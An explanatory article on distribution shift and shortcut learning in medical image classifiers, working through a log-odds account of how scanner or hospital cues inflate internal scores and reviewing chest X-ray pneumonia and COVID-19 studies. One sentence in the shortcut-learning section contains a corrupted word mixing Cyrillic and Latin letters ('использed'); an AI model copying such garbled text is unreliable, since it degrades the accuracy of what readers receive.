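# Distribution Shift in Medical Classifiers: When How, Where or From Whom Data Were Collected Predicts the Diagnosis

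## How a classifier comes to rely on where its data came from

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. In medicine, it often results from a change of hospital, a newer scanner or a different way of recruiting patients. A medical classifier takes a patient's record, usually an image, and returns a probability that the patient has some condition. If the scanner or hospital happens to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, the classifier can do very well in testing by recognising the scanner or hospital, then fail where that correlation no longer holds. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that one should normally expect performance to drop at a new site, partly because each site's clinical routines affect its records.

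### What a classifier learns, and how people test it

Training starts with a set of images labeled, for example, pneumonia or no pneumonia. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps until the outputs fit the labels about as closely as they can. The procedure contains no instruction to look at the lungs, and using any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label reduces the error. The model therefore ends up approximating P(Y|X), the probability in the training data of the diagnosis Y given the image X.

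Prevalence is the share of patients in a group who have the condition. A classifier flags patients whose scores are above a chosen threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only ranking, so halving every output would not change it. If a classifier is well calibrated, a doctor can take its probabilities at face value. For example, about one in five patients who get an output of 20% should have the condition.

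Doctors act when a patient's predicted risk crosses a threshold, so a model needs to do more than rank patients reasonably well by risk. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* reports results for a simple statistical model that was trained on one database to predict deaths in intensive care and then applied to another. The model correctly predicted 18 of 33 deaths (a sensitivity of 55%) and wrongly predicted death for 33 of 77 survivors (a specificity of 57%). These percentages are rough because there were so few patients.

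An internal test uses new records from the same sources as the training data, usually a portion that the developers set aside at random. An external test uses records from sources that supplied no training data. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data and then fitted to particular tasks) to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation for 173, about a quarter, and found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in 10.

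### Which shift is at issue

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use causal diagrams to sort the ways two datasets can differ. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from A to B if forcing A to change would change B. The arrow between image and label can run either way, depending on how the label was produced. Retouching a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so there the disease causes the image, but it could well change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", so there the image causes the label.

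Machine learning has names for the simplest kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but the probability of the diagnosis given an image stays the same. Under label shift, the prevalence of the disease changes, but the disease looks the same. Under concept shift, the same image would get a different diagnosis, for instance because two hospitals grade scans by different rules.

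A shortcut involves another variable, Z. This may be a collection variable, which describes how, where or when the record was obtained (the hospital, the scanner, the recruitment route), or a population characteristic, which describes who the patients are (their age, sex or severity of illness). In the shift considered here, P(X|Y,Z) stays stable; for example, pneumonia looks the same as before on images from a given machine. P(Y,Z) changes because different people, a different proportion of whom are ill, are now scanned on that machine.

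This fits badly under the three standard names. If the image shows which machine took it, then P(Y|X) changes as well, and the result looks like concept shift even though the definition of pneumonia has not changed. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call it provenance shift when Z is the source of the data, and they point out that the overall prevalence need not change. In one of their examples, two sites supply clinical notes for a classifier that looks for mentions of substance abuse. One site chose its training notes to include many such mentions. When that site later sends its ordinary notes, the classifier may overestimate the probability that they contain such mentions, even if the other site has not changed.

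### The scanner as a piece of evidence

Suppose the classifier can read Z from the image without error. Bayes' rule, applied among patients who share the same Z, then gives the log-odds of disease for the best possible predictor:

log-odds of Y=1 given X = log [ P(X|Y=1,Z) / P(X|Y=0,Z) ] + logit P(Y=1|Z)

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)). The bracket holds the evidence from the disease signs, which measures how many times more likely this image is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. The last term depends only on the prevalence of the disease among people with that value of Z. This term is the shortcut, a cue that predicts the diagnosis in training and that the model uses, but that is not evidence of the disease itself.

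Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, derive the same term by looking for the classifier that performs best on average over all combinations of label and cue, including rare ones. They find that this classifier results from subtracting from each label's score the logarithm of how often that label and the cue occur together in training. With two diagnoses, the subtraction removes exactly logit P(Y=1|Z).

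An invented example shows how large the term can be. A hospital trains a classifier on 1,000 patients from a ward, where the prevalence of pneumonia is 40%, and 1,000 from an outpatient clinic, where it is 2%. The ward and clinic use different scanners, which produce recognisably different images. Certain signs in the lungs appear in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, so finding them multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 3 (their likelihood ratio), and not finding them halves the odds. Another hospital, where the prevalence is 5%, then buys the classifier and scans all its patients on the type of machine used in the ward.

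| Setting | Prevalence | Output, signs present | Correct probability, signs present | Output, signs absent | Correct probability, signs absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 40% | 67% | 67% | 25% | 25% |
| Clinic | 2% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| New hospital, ward-type scanner | 5% | 67% | 14% | 25% | 3% |

On the ward, the odds of disease are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the signs in the image triple them to 2, a probability of 67%. In the clinic, the same signs raise the odds from about 0.02 to 0.06, a probability of 6%, and both outputs are right. At the new hospital, the signs should raise the odds from 0.053 to 0.158, a probability of about 14%, but the classifier still outputs 67% because the image carries the mark of the ward scanner.

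An internal test would not reveal the problem, because relying on the scanner improves the classifier's score at the training hospital. Scoring that hospital's patients by the scanner alone gives an AUC of 0.79, and scoring them by the lung signs alone gives 0.70. The classifier combines the two and reaches 0.86. At the new hospital its AUC drops to 0.70, because everyone has the same scanner and only the signs distinguish patients. Recalibration to local data would correct the probabilities there, since each patient's log-odds are too high by the same amount. At a hospital that owns both machines and assigns patients to them at random, a healthy patient without signs gets a probability of 25% on the ward-type machine, while an ill patient with signs gets 6% on the other. The AUC falls to 0.60, well below what the lung signs alone would achieve, and no single correction applied to all patients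 would fix this.

This error differs from plain label shift. A classifier that could not detect the scanner, trained on the same 2,000 patients (21% of them ill), would give everyone with the signs an output of 44%. That is also too high for a hospital with a prevalence of 5%, but the error is the same on every machine. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) isolate the shortcut by holding the overall prevalence fixed and varying only the association between diagnosis and cue. Under their assumptions, the best predictor when diagnosis and cue are independent uses only the features that the disease itself affects, and its average error stays the same however the association later changes.

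Real images may only partly reveal which scanner produced them. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write P(Y|X) as a weighted mixture of predictions, one for each group of patients, with weights that depend on how well the image reveals the group. The classifier can apply a separate rule to each group if the image fully reveals it, but applies the same blended rule to everyone if the image reveals nothing about the group. How much an image reveals varies a good deal between types of image. In their tests, classifiers could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.64 on photographs of the retina and about 0.98 on chest X-rays.

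Even a well-trained model can come to rely on where its data came from. Jones and Glocker stress that a perfect learner would reproduce the bias of its dataset, and in the ward example ignoring the scanner would have been a mistake by every measure available at the time. Actual neural networks also tend to rely on the easy cue even where the signs of disease would have been enough. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have использed shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position instead, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around. On test pictures that kept the original arrangement,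 classifying by shape, white pixels or position would have given the same score.

Geirhos and colleagues call all such failures shortcut learning, including those of an image classifier that fails to recognise cows away from grass and a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals. They also doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, because more data from the same sources contains the same regularities.

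### When a cue does harm

A cue of this sort harms patients when four things are true at once:

1. The cue goes with the diagnosis in the training data.
2. The classifier can detect the cue in the input.
3. The classifier's output depends on the cue.
4. The link between cue and diagnosis changes in use.

Being able to detect a patient characteristic in a model's encoding doesn't prove that the model uses it, though people often assume it does. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, warned that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses what it encodes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, have since tried to measure the difference on 230,697 chest X-rays from one hospital. They took the list of numbers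 a foundation model produces for each image, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, retrained a simple classifier on the remainder, and recorded how far its AUC fell. Sex was the easiest characteristic to detect, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure, which was harder to detect (0.774), lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018, the largest drop for any of the 24 characteristics.

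The loss tended to be larger when the characteristic was more strongly associated with the finding in that hospital's patients, and the strength of this association accounted for about half of the variation in the loss. The formula above would lead one to expect this, since a cue that leaves the prevalence unchanged adds nothing to the log-odds. However, the subtraction was linear, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97. The result therefore covers only simple classifiers on top of fixed image features at one hospital, and a network trained end to end might behave differently.

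Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, also found that reliance on a shortcut depended on the degree of confounding in the training data (confounding is an association that lets one variable stand in for another). Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, deliberately created such an association in a set of chest X-rays. They removed older patients without fluid around the lungs and younger patients with it, until patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.882 to 0.901, but the gaps in error rates between age groups widened sharply, so selecting a model by AUC alone would have favored the one with the larger gaps.

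Using a cue can also be appropriate. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and Brown and colleagues note that a classifier that ignored such facts might perform less well. If the new hospital in the example had sent the same kinds of patients to the same kinds of scanner as the old one, an output of 67% would have been correct there. Jones and Glocker prove that when the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data, removing information that the model would have used reduces its accuracy. Removing it makes sense only if the link between the cue and the diagnosis is expected to change. That expectation is a claim about hospitals and patients that cannot be confirmed or ruled out from a dataset alone.

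### Where the link comes from

Some links arise from how the data were collected. Developers take ill patients from one place and healthy ones from another, or a site supplies records it chose because they contained many cases, as in the substance-abuse notes. Selection can also be less obvious. Castro and colleagues observe that dermatologists biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy results misrepresents moles in general. When both the appearance of the image and the diagnosis influence whether a record is included, selection can create an association between them that does not exist in the population. Such links are unlikely to last, since the next hospital will not recruit patients in the same way.

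Other links come from the population. Most diseases are more common in older people, whose scans also show signs of age. Such a link may be stable enough to use in the prediction, but age can also vary with the equipment. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on scans from a powerful research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in clinics on older men scanned with ordinary machines. They warn that because age and image quality change together, a model could wrongly learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

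Treatment already given is a different kind of cue, because it results from the disease. Tan and colleagues assume that the source of a record influences both its contents and the diagnosis, whereas here the disease leads to treatment, which then changes the image. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rayed patients have a collapsed lung, and 160 of those 200 already have a chest drain, while nobody else has one. Only 40 of the 840 patients without a drain have a collapsed lung, just under 5%, so a classifier that detects drains will treat the absence of a drain as evidence of health. If it is then used in an emergency department where the prevalence is also 20% but no one has been treated yet, it will start every patient at about 5%. For a patient whose signs have a likelihood ratio of 3, it will output 13%, when the correct probability is 43%.

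## Pneumonia on chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The invented example of the ward and clinic closely resembles a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and tested whether a pneumonia classifier trained in one place would work in another. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 images, of which 1.2% were labeled as pneumonia. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396, of which 34.2% were positive. Indiana University's patient care network supplied 3,807, of which 39 (1.0%) were positive.

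### Labels, patients and network

All the labels came from radiologists' written reports, but the labelling method differed for each hospital system. Curators read the Indiana reports and labelled them by hand. A program with handwritten rules searched the NIH reports for statements of disease. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the words and word pairs in 405 hand-labelled reports, then used it to label the rest. This method was the most liberal, because it counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

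The patients differed as well. Most of the Mount Sinai images were taken at the bedside with portable machines, which are used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai, 50 at Indiana and 47 at NIH. Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence of 34.2% therefore reflects both sicker patients and looser labels, and the study could not separate the two. If looser labels account for much of it, a network that recognises Mount Sinai images is partly predicting how the hospital's reports were turned into labels.

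The network was a DenseNet-121 with about seven million parameters, already trained on ordinary photographs. Zech and colleagues chose it to reproduce CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia classifier. They shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and trained the network to predict nine findings at once, though they evaluated only pneumonia. At NIH and Mount Sinai, they used 70% of patients for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. No patient appeared in more than one group. They used no Indiana images in training the pneumonia models.

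### Why pooling two hospitals raised the score

They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The AUCs were:

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse on the other hospital system's X-rays than on X-rays from their own. Both also scored lower at Indiana, but those differences could be due to chance. The jointly trained model dropped the most, from 0.931 on its internal test to 0.815 at Indiana.

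Joint training hardly changed how well the network could tell patients with pneumonia from those without it within either hospital system. On Mount Sinai patients alone, the joint model reached an AUC of 0.805, about the same as the 0.802 of the model trained only there. On NIH patients alone, it reached 0.733, slightly below the NIH model's 0.750. Its AUC of 0.931 on both groups combined is therefore not evidence of a large benefit from training on more data.

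The explanation is that in a pooled test, many of the pairs of ill and healthy patients behind the AUC come from two different hospitals. Consider a model that ignores the lungs entirely and gives all Mount Sinai images one score and all NIH images a lower one. It ranks a pair correctly if the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and it ties if both are from the same place. A tie counts as half. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of the other images that do. Then

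AUC = TPR(1−FPR) + ½[TPR·FPR + (1−TPR)(1−FPR)] = ½ + (TPR − FPR)/2

A classifier could use only the hospital system, labeling every image from Mount Sinai as pneumonia and every other image as not pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, so this classifier's true positive rate is 0.915. Mount Sinai also supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, so the false positive rate is 0.201. The AUC is 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2, or about 0.857.

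After an external review of the analysis, Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model on their test images and got 0.861. The calculation above gives a slightly different result because it uses all the images, not just the test images. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity they report imply that about 35.7% of the Mount Sinai test images were positive, slightly more than in the full set, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

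The same approach accounts for the joint model's AUC of 0.931. In 73% of pairs, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH. In 18% both are from Mount Sinai, in 7% both are from NIH, and in 2% the ill patient is from NIH and the healthy one is from Mount Sinai. If the model ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked patients within each system as well as the table indicates, its AUC would be 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or 0.929. Other rankings could give the same total, so the close match does not prove that the model separated the two systems completely.

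Some of this inflation comes from the test set alone. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on the pooled test set, higher than on either hospital system's images separately. It must have tended to give Mount Sinai patients higher pneumonia scores than NIH patients, either because they looked sicker or because their images differed in some other way.

The difference matters for screening. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases. The joint model then wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia on the pooled test set, 55% at Mount Sinai alone, and 77% at NIH and Indiana. At Indiana, that meant about 2,900 false alarms to find 38 of the 39 cases.

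The jointly trained model had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana, but 0.931 would have been far too high an estimate of its AUC there.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The drop at Indiana could have many causes. Its patients, machines and labels all differed from those in the training data, and its AUC is imprecise because it rests on only 39 positive images (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The datasets differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospital systems. Overall prevalence was 5% in every dataset and was the same for men and women.

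They trained a new network on each dataset and tested it on held-out patients from the same dataset and on the Indiana images. The fourth column below shows what ranking by hospital alone would achieve, calculated with the formula above.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC from hospital alone | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.758 | 0.641 |
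| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.711 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.500 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.711 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.758 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally prevalent at NIH and Mount Sinai, the internal and external AUCs were almost identical, at 0.739 and 0.732, so moving to an unfamiliar hospital system caused no measurable loss by itself. As the two prevalences moved apart, the internal AUC rose and the AUC at Indiana fell, whichever system had more of the cases. The internal AUC rose more when Mount Sinai had more of the cases, which makes sense because the networks also ranked patients better within Mount Sinai than within NIH.

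This is stronger evidence than the natural comparison because the hospitals, network, number of patients and external test stayed the same. If unfamiliar machines or different labels at Indiana were the whole explanation, the balanced model's performance should have dropped there too. The log-odds formula predicts the same pattern.

The evidence for the inflated internal score is stronger than the evidence for harm at Indiana. The gap between internal and external AUC was statistically significant for all four unbalanced datasets, but the confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score, 0.552 to 0.730, overlaps widely with that for the balanced model, 0.645 to 0.819. Differences between the hospitals also include any differences between their patients. Zech and colleagues balanced sex but did not report balancing age or severity, so a network could have raised its internal score by recognising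 older patients as well as the scanner.

### How the network could tell the hospitals apart

Identifying which hospital system an X-ray came from was far easier than recognising pneumonia. A network trained to identify the hospital system correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

The network identified the hospital system partly from a small metal marker that technicians place near the edge of the picture to show which side of the body is which. Hospitals use different markers, and the network relied on them heavily, but it could also identify the system from other parts of the image. Zech and colleagues divided the network's view of each image into a grid of 49 regions and calculated the prediction from each region alone. In a sample of 100 NIH images, the network could identify NIH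 with at least 95% certainty from an average of 36 regions per image, and from at least 21 in every image. Image compression or processing could leave traces across a whole picture that identify where it came from.

The problem also arose within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai were taken on inpatient wards or in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The investigators noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

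Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. For two patients with the same signs in the lungs, a classifier that used this difference would give the ward patient about 1.4 times the odds of pneumonia. The cue would hardly show up in an overall test, because more than nine in ten of these images came from the wards, and ranking patients by department alone therefore gives an AUC of only 0.51. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia classifier used the department, so the result shows only that the cue was available.

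*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a plain-language post by one of the investigators, uses heatmaps to show which regions of individual NIH images raised or lowered the predicted risk. The network gave one image with pneumonia a 5% probability of the disease, higher than it gave about 97% of the dataset. The lower edges of the image raised that probability most, while two of the most suspicious areas of the lung lowered it. In other images, the word "PORTABLE" printed in a corner raised the predicted risk.

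The post points out that this last cue might well carry over to other hospitals, since doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too ill to leave their beds. An external test would then show no drop in performance. The classifier would still be of little help to a doctor who already knew the patient was ill and ordered the X-ray to find out what was in the lungs.

### Newer networks and foundation models

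Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that networks can identify where a chest X-ray came from. They don't support the claim that accuracy always falls at a new hospital, which Zech and colleagues did not make.

In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested whether a network could tell which collection a chest X-ray came from after they removed the most obvious clues. They took 100,000 images from each of four public collections (NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain), converted them to the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the two top corners, where markers usually appear. A standard network, ResNet50, still identified the collection with an F1 score (which balances missed and false identifications) of 99.3 out of 100. It scored 99.0 when everything but the heart, the lungs and the structures between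 them was blacked out, and 88.6 when it was given only thin white outlines of the organs. Guessing would score about 25.

The outlines contain no scanner noise or image texture, so they probably reflect how patients were positioned or who the patients were, although the program that drew the outlines may also have worked differently on each collection. Some of the clues in the full images may come from how each collection was prepared for release, so a classifier that recognises NIH images in this test might not recognise an image straight from an NIH scanner.

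Foundation models retain this kind of information too. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained a simple linear classifier to predict an image's source from the numerical descriptions that 18 public models produce for it. On X-rays from a collection covering 79 American sites, the classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 86% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. It identified the institution, out of 37, with 47% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common one.

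Those figures are well below the 99.9% reported in 2018, but the task was harder. It involved 37 institutions across three health systems rather than just the three systems, and the foundation models themselves were not trained for it. Only some of the 18 models were built for chest X-rays, and others were trained on tissue slides or everyday photographs. The experiment did not vary prevalence between institutions, so it does not show whether a pneumonia classifier built on these models would use the information they encode. Kim and colleagues' results at one hospital suggest that it would where the association is strong.

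Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also fitted classifiers for common chest findings on the Boston images and tested them elsewhere. The average AUC fell by 0.077 at Stanford, by 0.040 at NIH and by 0.151 on X-rays of Vietnamese children. It did not change significantly in Spain or on X-rays from two Hanoi hospitals. The classifiers used only each image's similarity to a set of reference X-rays. This carried less information about the scanner than the full description of the image, so the losses might differ for classifiers that use the full description. Some of the foundation models had also been pretrained on several of the test collections, so the losses could be larger at a new hospital.

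Two studies of conventional networks found very different drops in AUC between NIH and Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven networks on each of four collections. The AUC of their DenseNet161 fell from 0.921 at NIH to 0.516 at Stanford, barely better than chance. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested the smaller DenseNet-121, whose AUC, averaged over eight findings, fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford.

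The two hospitals can't account for a difference that large. The studies used different findings, image selections and labels, and Rafferty and Rajan ran each network with a single random seed. Their near-chance results shouldn't be taken as typical of classifiers moved to another hospital, especially as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found much smaller losses.

The AUC of Chapagai and colleagues' network rose in Hanoi, from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings. They attribute the rise to better labels, because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi diagnoses, while a program had extracted the NIH diagnoses from reports. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report a check that supports this explanation, in which a radiologist reviewed a sample of images and agreed with 86% of the Hanoi labels but only 63% of the NIH labels. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a model tested internally on noisy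 labels could do better on a carefully labelled external set.

The choice of cases can also distort the comparison. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a report on a chest X-ray classification competition, compares an internal test set from Spain with an external one from NIH. Scoliosis appeared in 80% of the 305 Spanish images, while the organisers had enriched the NIH set by screening reports for candidates and having radiologists confirm them. The report therefore cautions against attributing the performance gap to the hospital alone.

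A classifier can also maintain a steady AUC while failing in a way that matters more to patients. Chapagai and colleagues kept the thresholds chosen on NIH data, as a hospital might if it installed the classifier without adjusting it. At Stanford, the DenseNet's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs (edema) fell from 42% to 0.8%, and for an enlarged heart from 41% to 14%, although the AUC for both findings stayed above 0.82. The DenseNet still tended to give patients with edema higher scores than patients without it, but almost none of those scores were high enough for the patient to be flagged.

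## COVID-19 detectors trained on sick and healthy people recruited separately

Many of the first COVID-19 classifiers learned from data in which all the patients with the disease came from one source and all those without it came from another. In Zech and colleagues' study, by contrast, every hospital system supplied X-rays both with and without pneumonia, though in very different proportions. Images of the new disease were scarce, so in early 2020 many researchers took their positive X-rays from a collection that its curators had gathered from scientific papers and websites and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. X-rays of people without COVID-19 were plentiful, because older collections such as the one from NIH held images taken before the pandemic, when nobody could have had the disease.

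When the prevalence of COVID-19 is 100% in one source and 0% in the other, any systematic difference between the sources matches the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe this as near worst-case confounding. The prevalence term in the log-odds formula is plus or minus infinity, so once the best possible predictor has recognised the source, nothing in the lungs can change its answer. A classifier that recognises the source and ignores the lungs has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, which gives it an AUC of 1 on an internal test.

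Some of the usual corrections also fail when the source of the data perfectly predicts the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues' correction subtracts the prevalence term, which is impossible when that term is infinite. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model to use only features that do not reveal the source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work here, because the source and the diagnosis are effectively the same variable.

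This design was common. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Mulrenan, Rhode and Fischer, 2022) lists the data used in 11 studies of COVID-19 detection on X-rays. Nine of the 11 used the GitHub collection for at least some of their positive images, and most of those nine took their negatives from other public collections. Only one of the 11 tested its model on independent data, a set of 30 images. The review excluded studies with 100 or fewer images of confirmed cases, so these were not the weakest studies of the period.

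Choosing ill people for the comparison group does not solve the problem if their X-rays come from a different source. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes an experiment comparing 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Both groups were ill, but a classifier can still separate them using anything about X-ray equipment or image processing that changed between the two periods.

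### Training on one pair of sources and testing on another

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to know how much of such a classifier's performance would survive a change of sources. They built two datasets from four public collections:

| Dataset | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408 images of 262 patients, from scientific papers and websites | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, from NIH |
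| II | 1,596 images of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I followed the usual design. Dataset II was meant to be a more favourable case, because the same research team had published both halves, which came from the same region. The investigators removed side views and X-rays of patients lying down, so they used fewer images than the table lists. Their main network was a DenseNet-121, pretrained as in Zech and colleagues' study.

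The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half of their performance on Dataset II. If performance means AUC above the chance level of 0.5, an AUC close to 1 would fall to about 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II showed the same pattern in reverse. This surprised the investigators, who had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts because its images came from a single region. But its positive and negative images still came from separate collections, one covering several hospitals and the other just one. The collections also dated from different periods, so the equipment may have changed.

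A drop in performance on external data alone does not prove that the networks had learned to recognise the source of the images. The general chest X-ray classifiers that Rafferty and Rajan tested also did worse on other collections, even though each collection included images with and without the findings. The estimate for Dataset I is also imprecise for positive cases, because the internal test set included only a tenth of the GitHub collection, at most about 40 images.

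DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested other explanations. One was that the network had too many parameters, which earlier work had suggested makes models especially prone to learning confounders. They trained an older, simpler network, AlexNet. They also trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on 1,024 features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. Neither model generalized better to the other dataset. Predicting COVID-19 alone, instead of together with 14 other findings, did not help either.

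Another possible explanation was concept shift, in which the label "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Authors tend to publish X-rays on which the disease is easy to see, so the GitHub positives probably showed clear signs. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs, and a network that had correctly learned the visible signs would miss them. To check this, the investigators relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but the gap remained. This makes concept shift an unlikely explanation, although the relabelled Spanish positives may still have been less severe or less typical than the cases chosen for publication.

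### Finding the cues and changing them

The investigators then looked for the cues directly by drawing saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affect a model's output. Their method compares an image with a set of reference images, here X-rays without COVID-19. It gradually blends a reference image into the image being examined and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way.

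Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the side markers, or arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the GitHub collection. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, the bottom corners were the most strongly highlighted regions, and in another, only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in either place. Such maps show which parts of an image a model is sensitive to, but the viewer has to guess what the model detected there.

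DeGrave and colleagues then used a CycleGAN to investigate what would have to change for an X-ray without COVID-19 to look like one with it. A CycleGAN has two image-generating networks that are trained together. One turns negative X-rays into apparent positives and the other does the reverse, while two more networks are trained to distinguish the results from real images of the target group. The generators are also trained so that converting an image and then converting it back returns the original, which makes them less likely to produce an image of a different patient.

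The generators made the lungs cloudier when they added COVID-19 and clearer when they removed it, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite group, so the generators had changed most of what the classifiers used. Because the generators changed the lungs and the markers together, this test could not show how much each contributed.

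The investigators edited X-rays one feature at a time to measure how much each feature affected the model's output. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size and counted how many changed the output more than the marker did. They also noticed that the shoulders were at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones, so they moved the shoulders in a negative image up to its top corners and compared the effect with that of moving random patches to the same place. The table gives the results for their example images, with the changes in log-odds converted into changes in odds.

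| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | about 1,000,000 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | about 280 times lower | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | about 710 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

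For comparison, the lung signs in the invented ward example multiplied the odds by 3. A network trained on two groups that it can separate perfectly tends to produce extreme outputs, so even a millionfold change may not reverse a diagnosis. The control makes the result convincing because it shows that the network responded to the marker itself and not just to any change in the image. This is stronger evidence than the saliency maps, although it comes from a few images.

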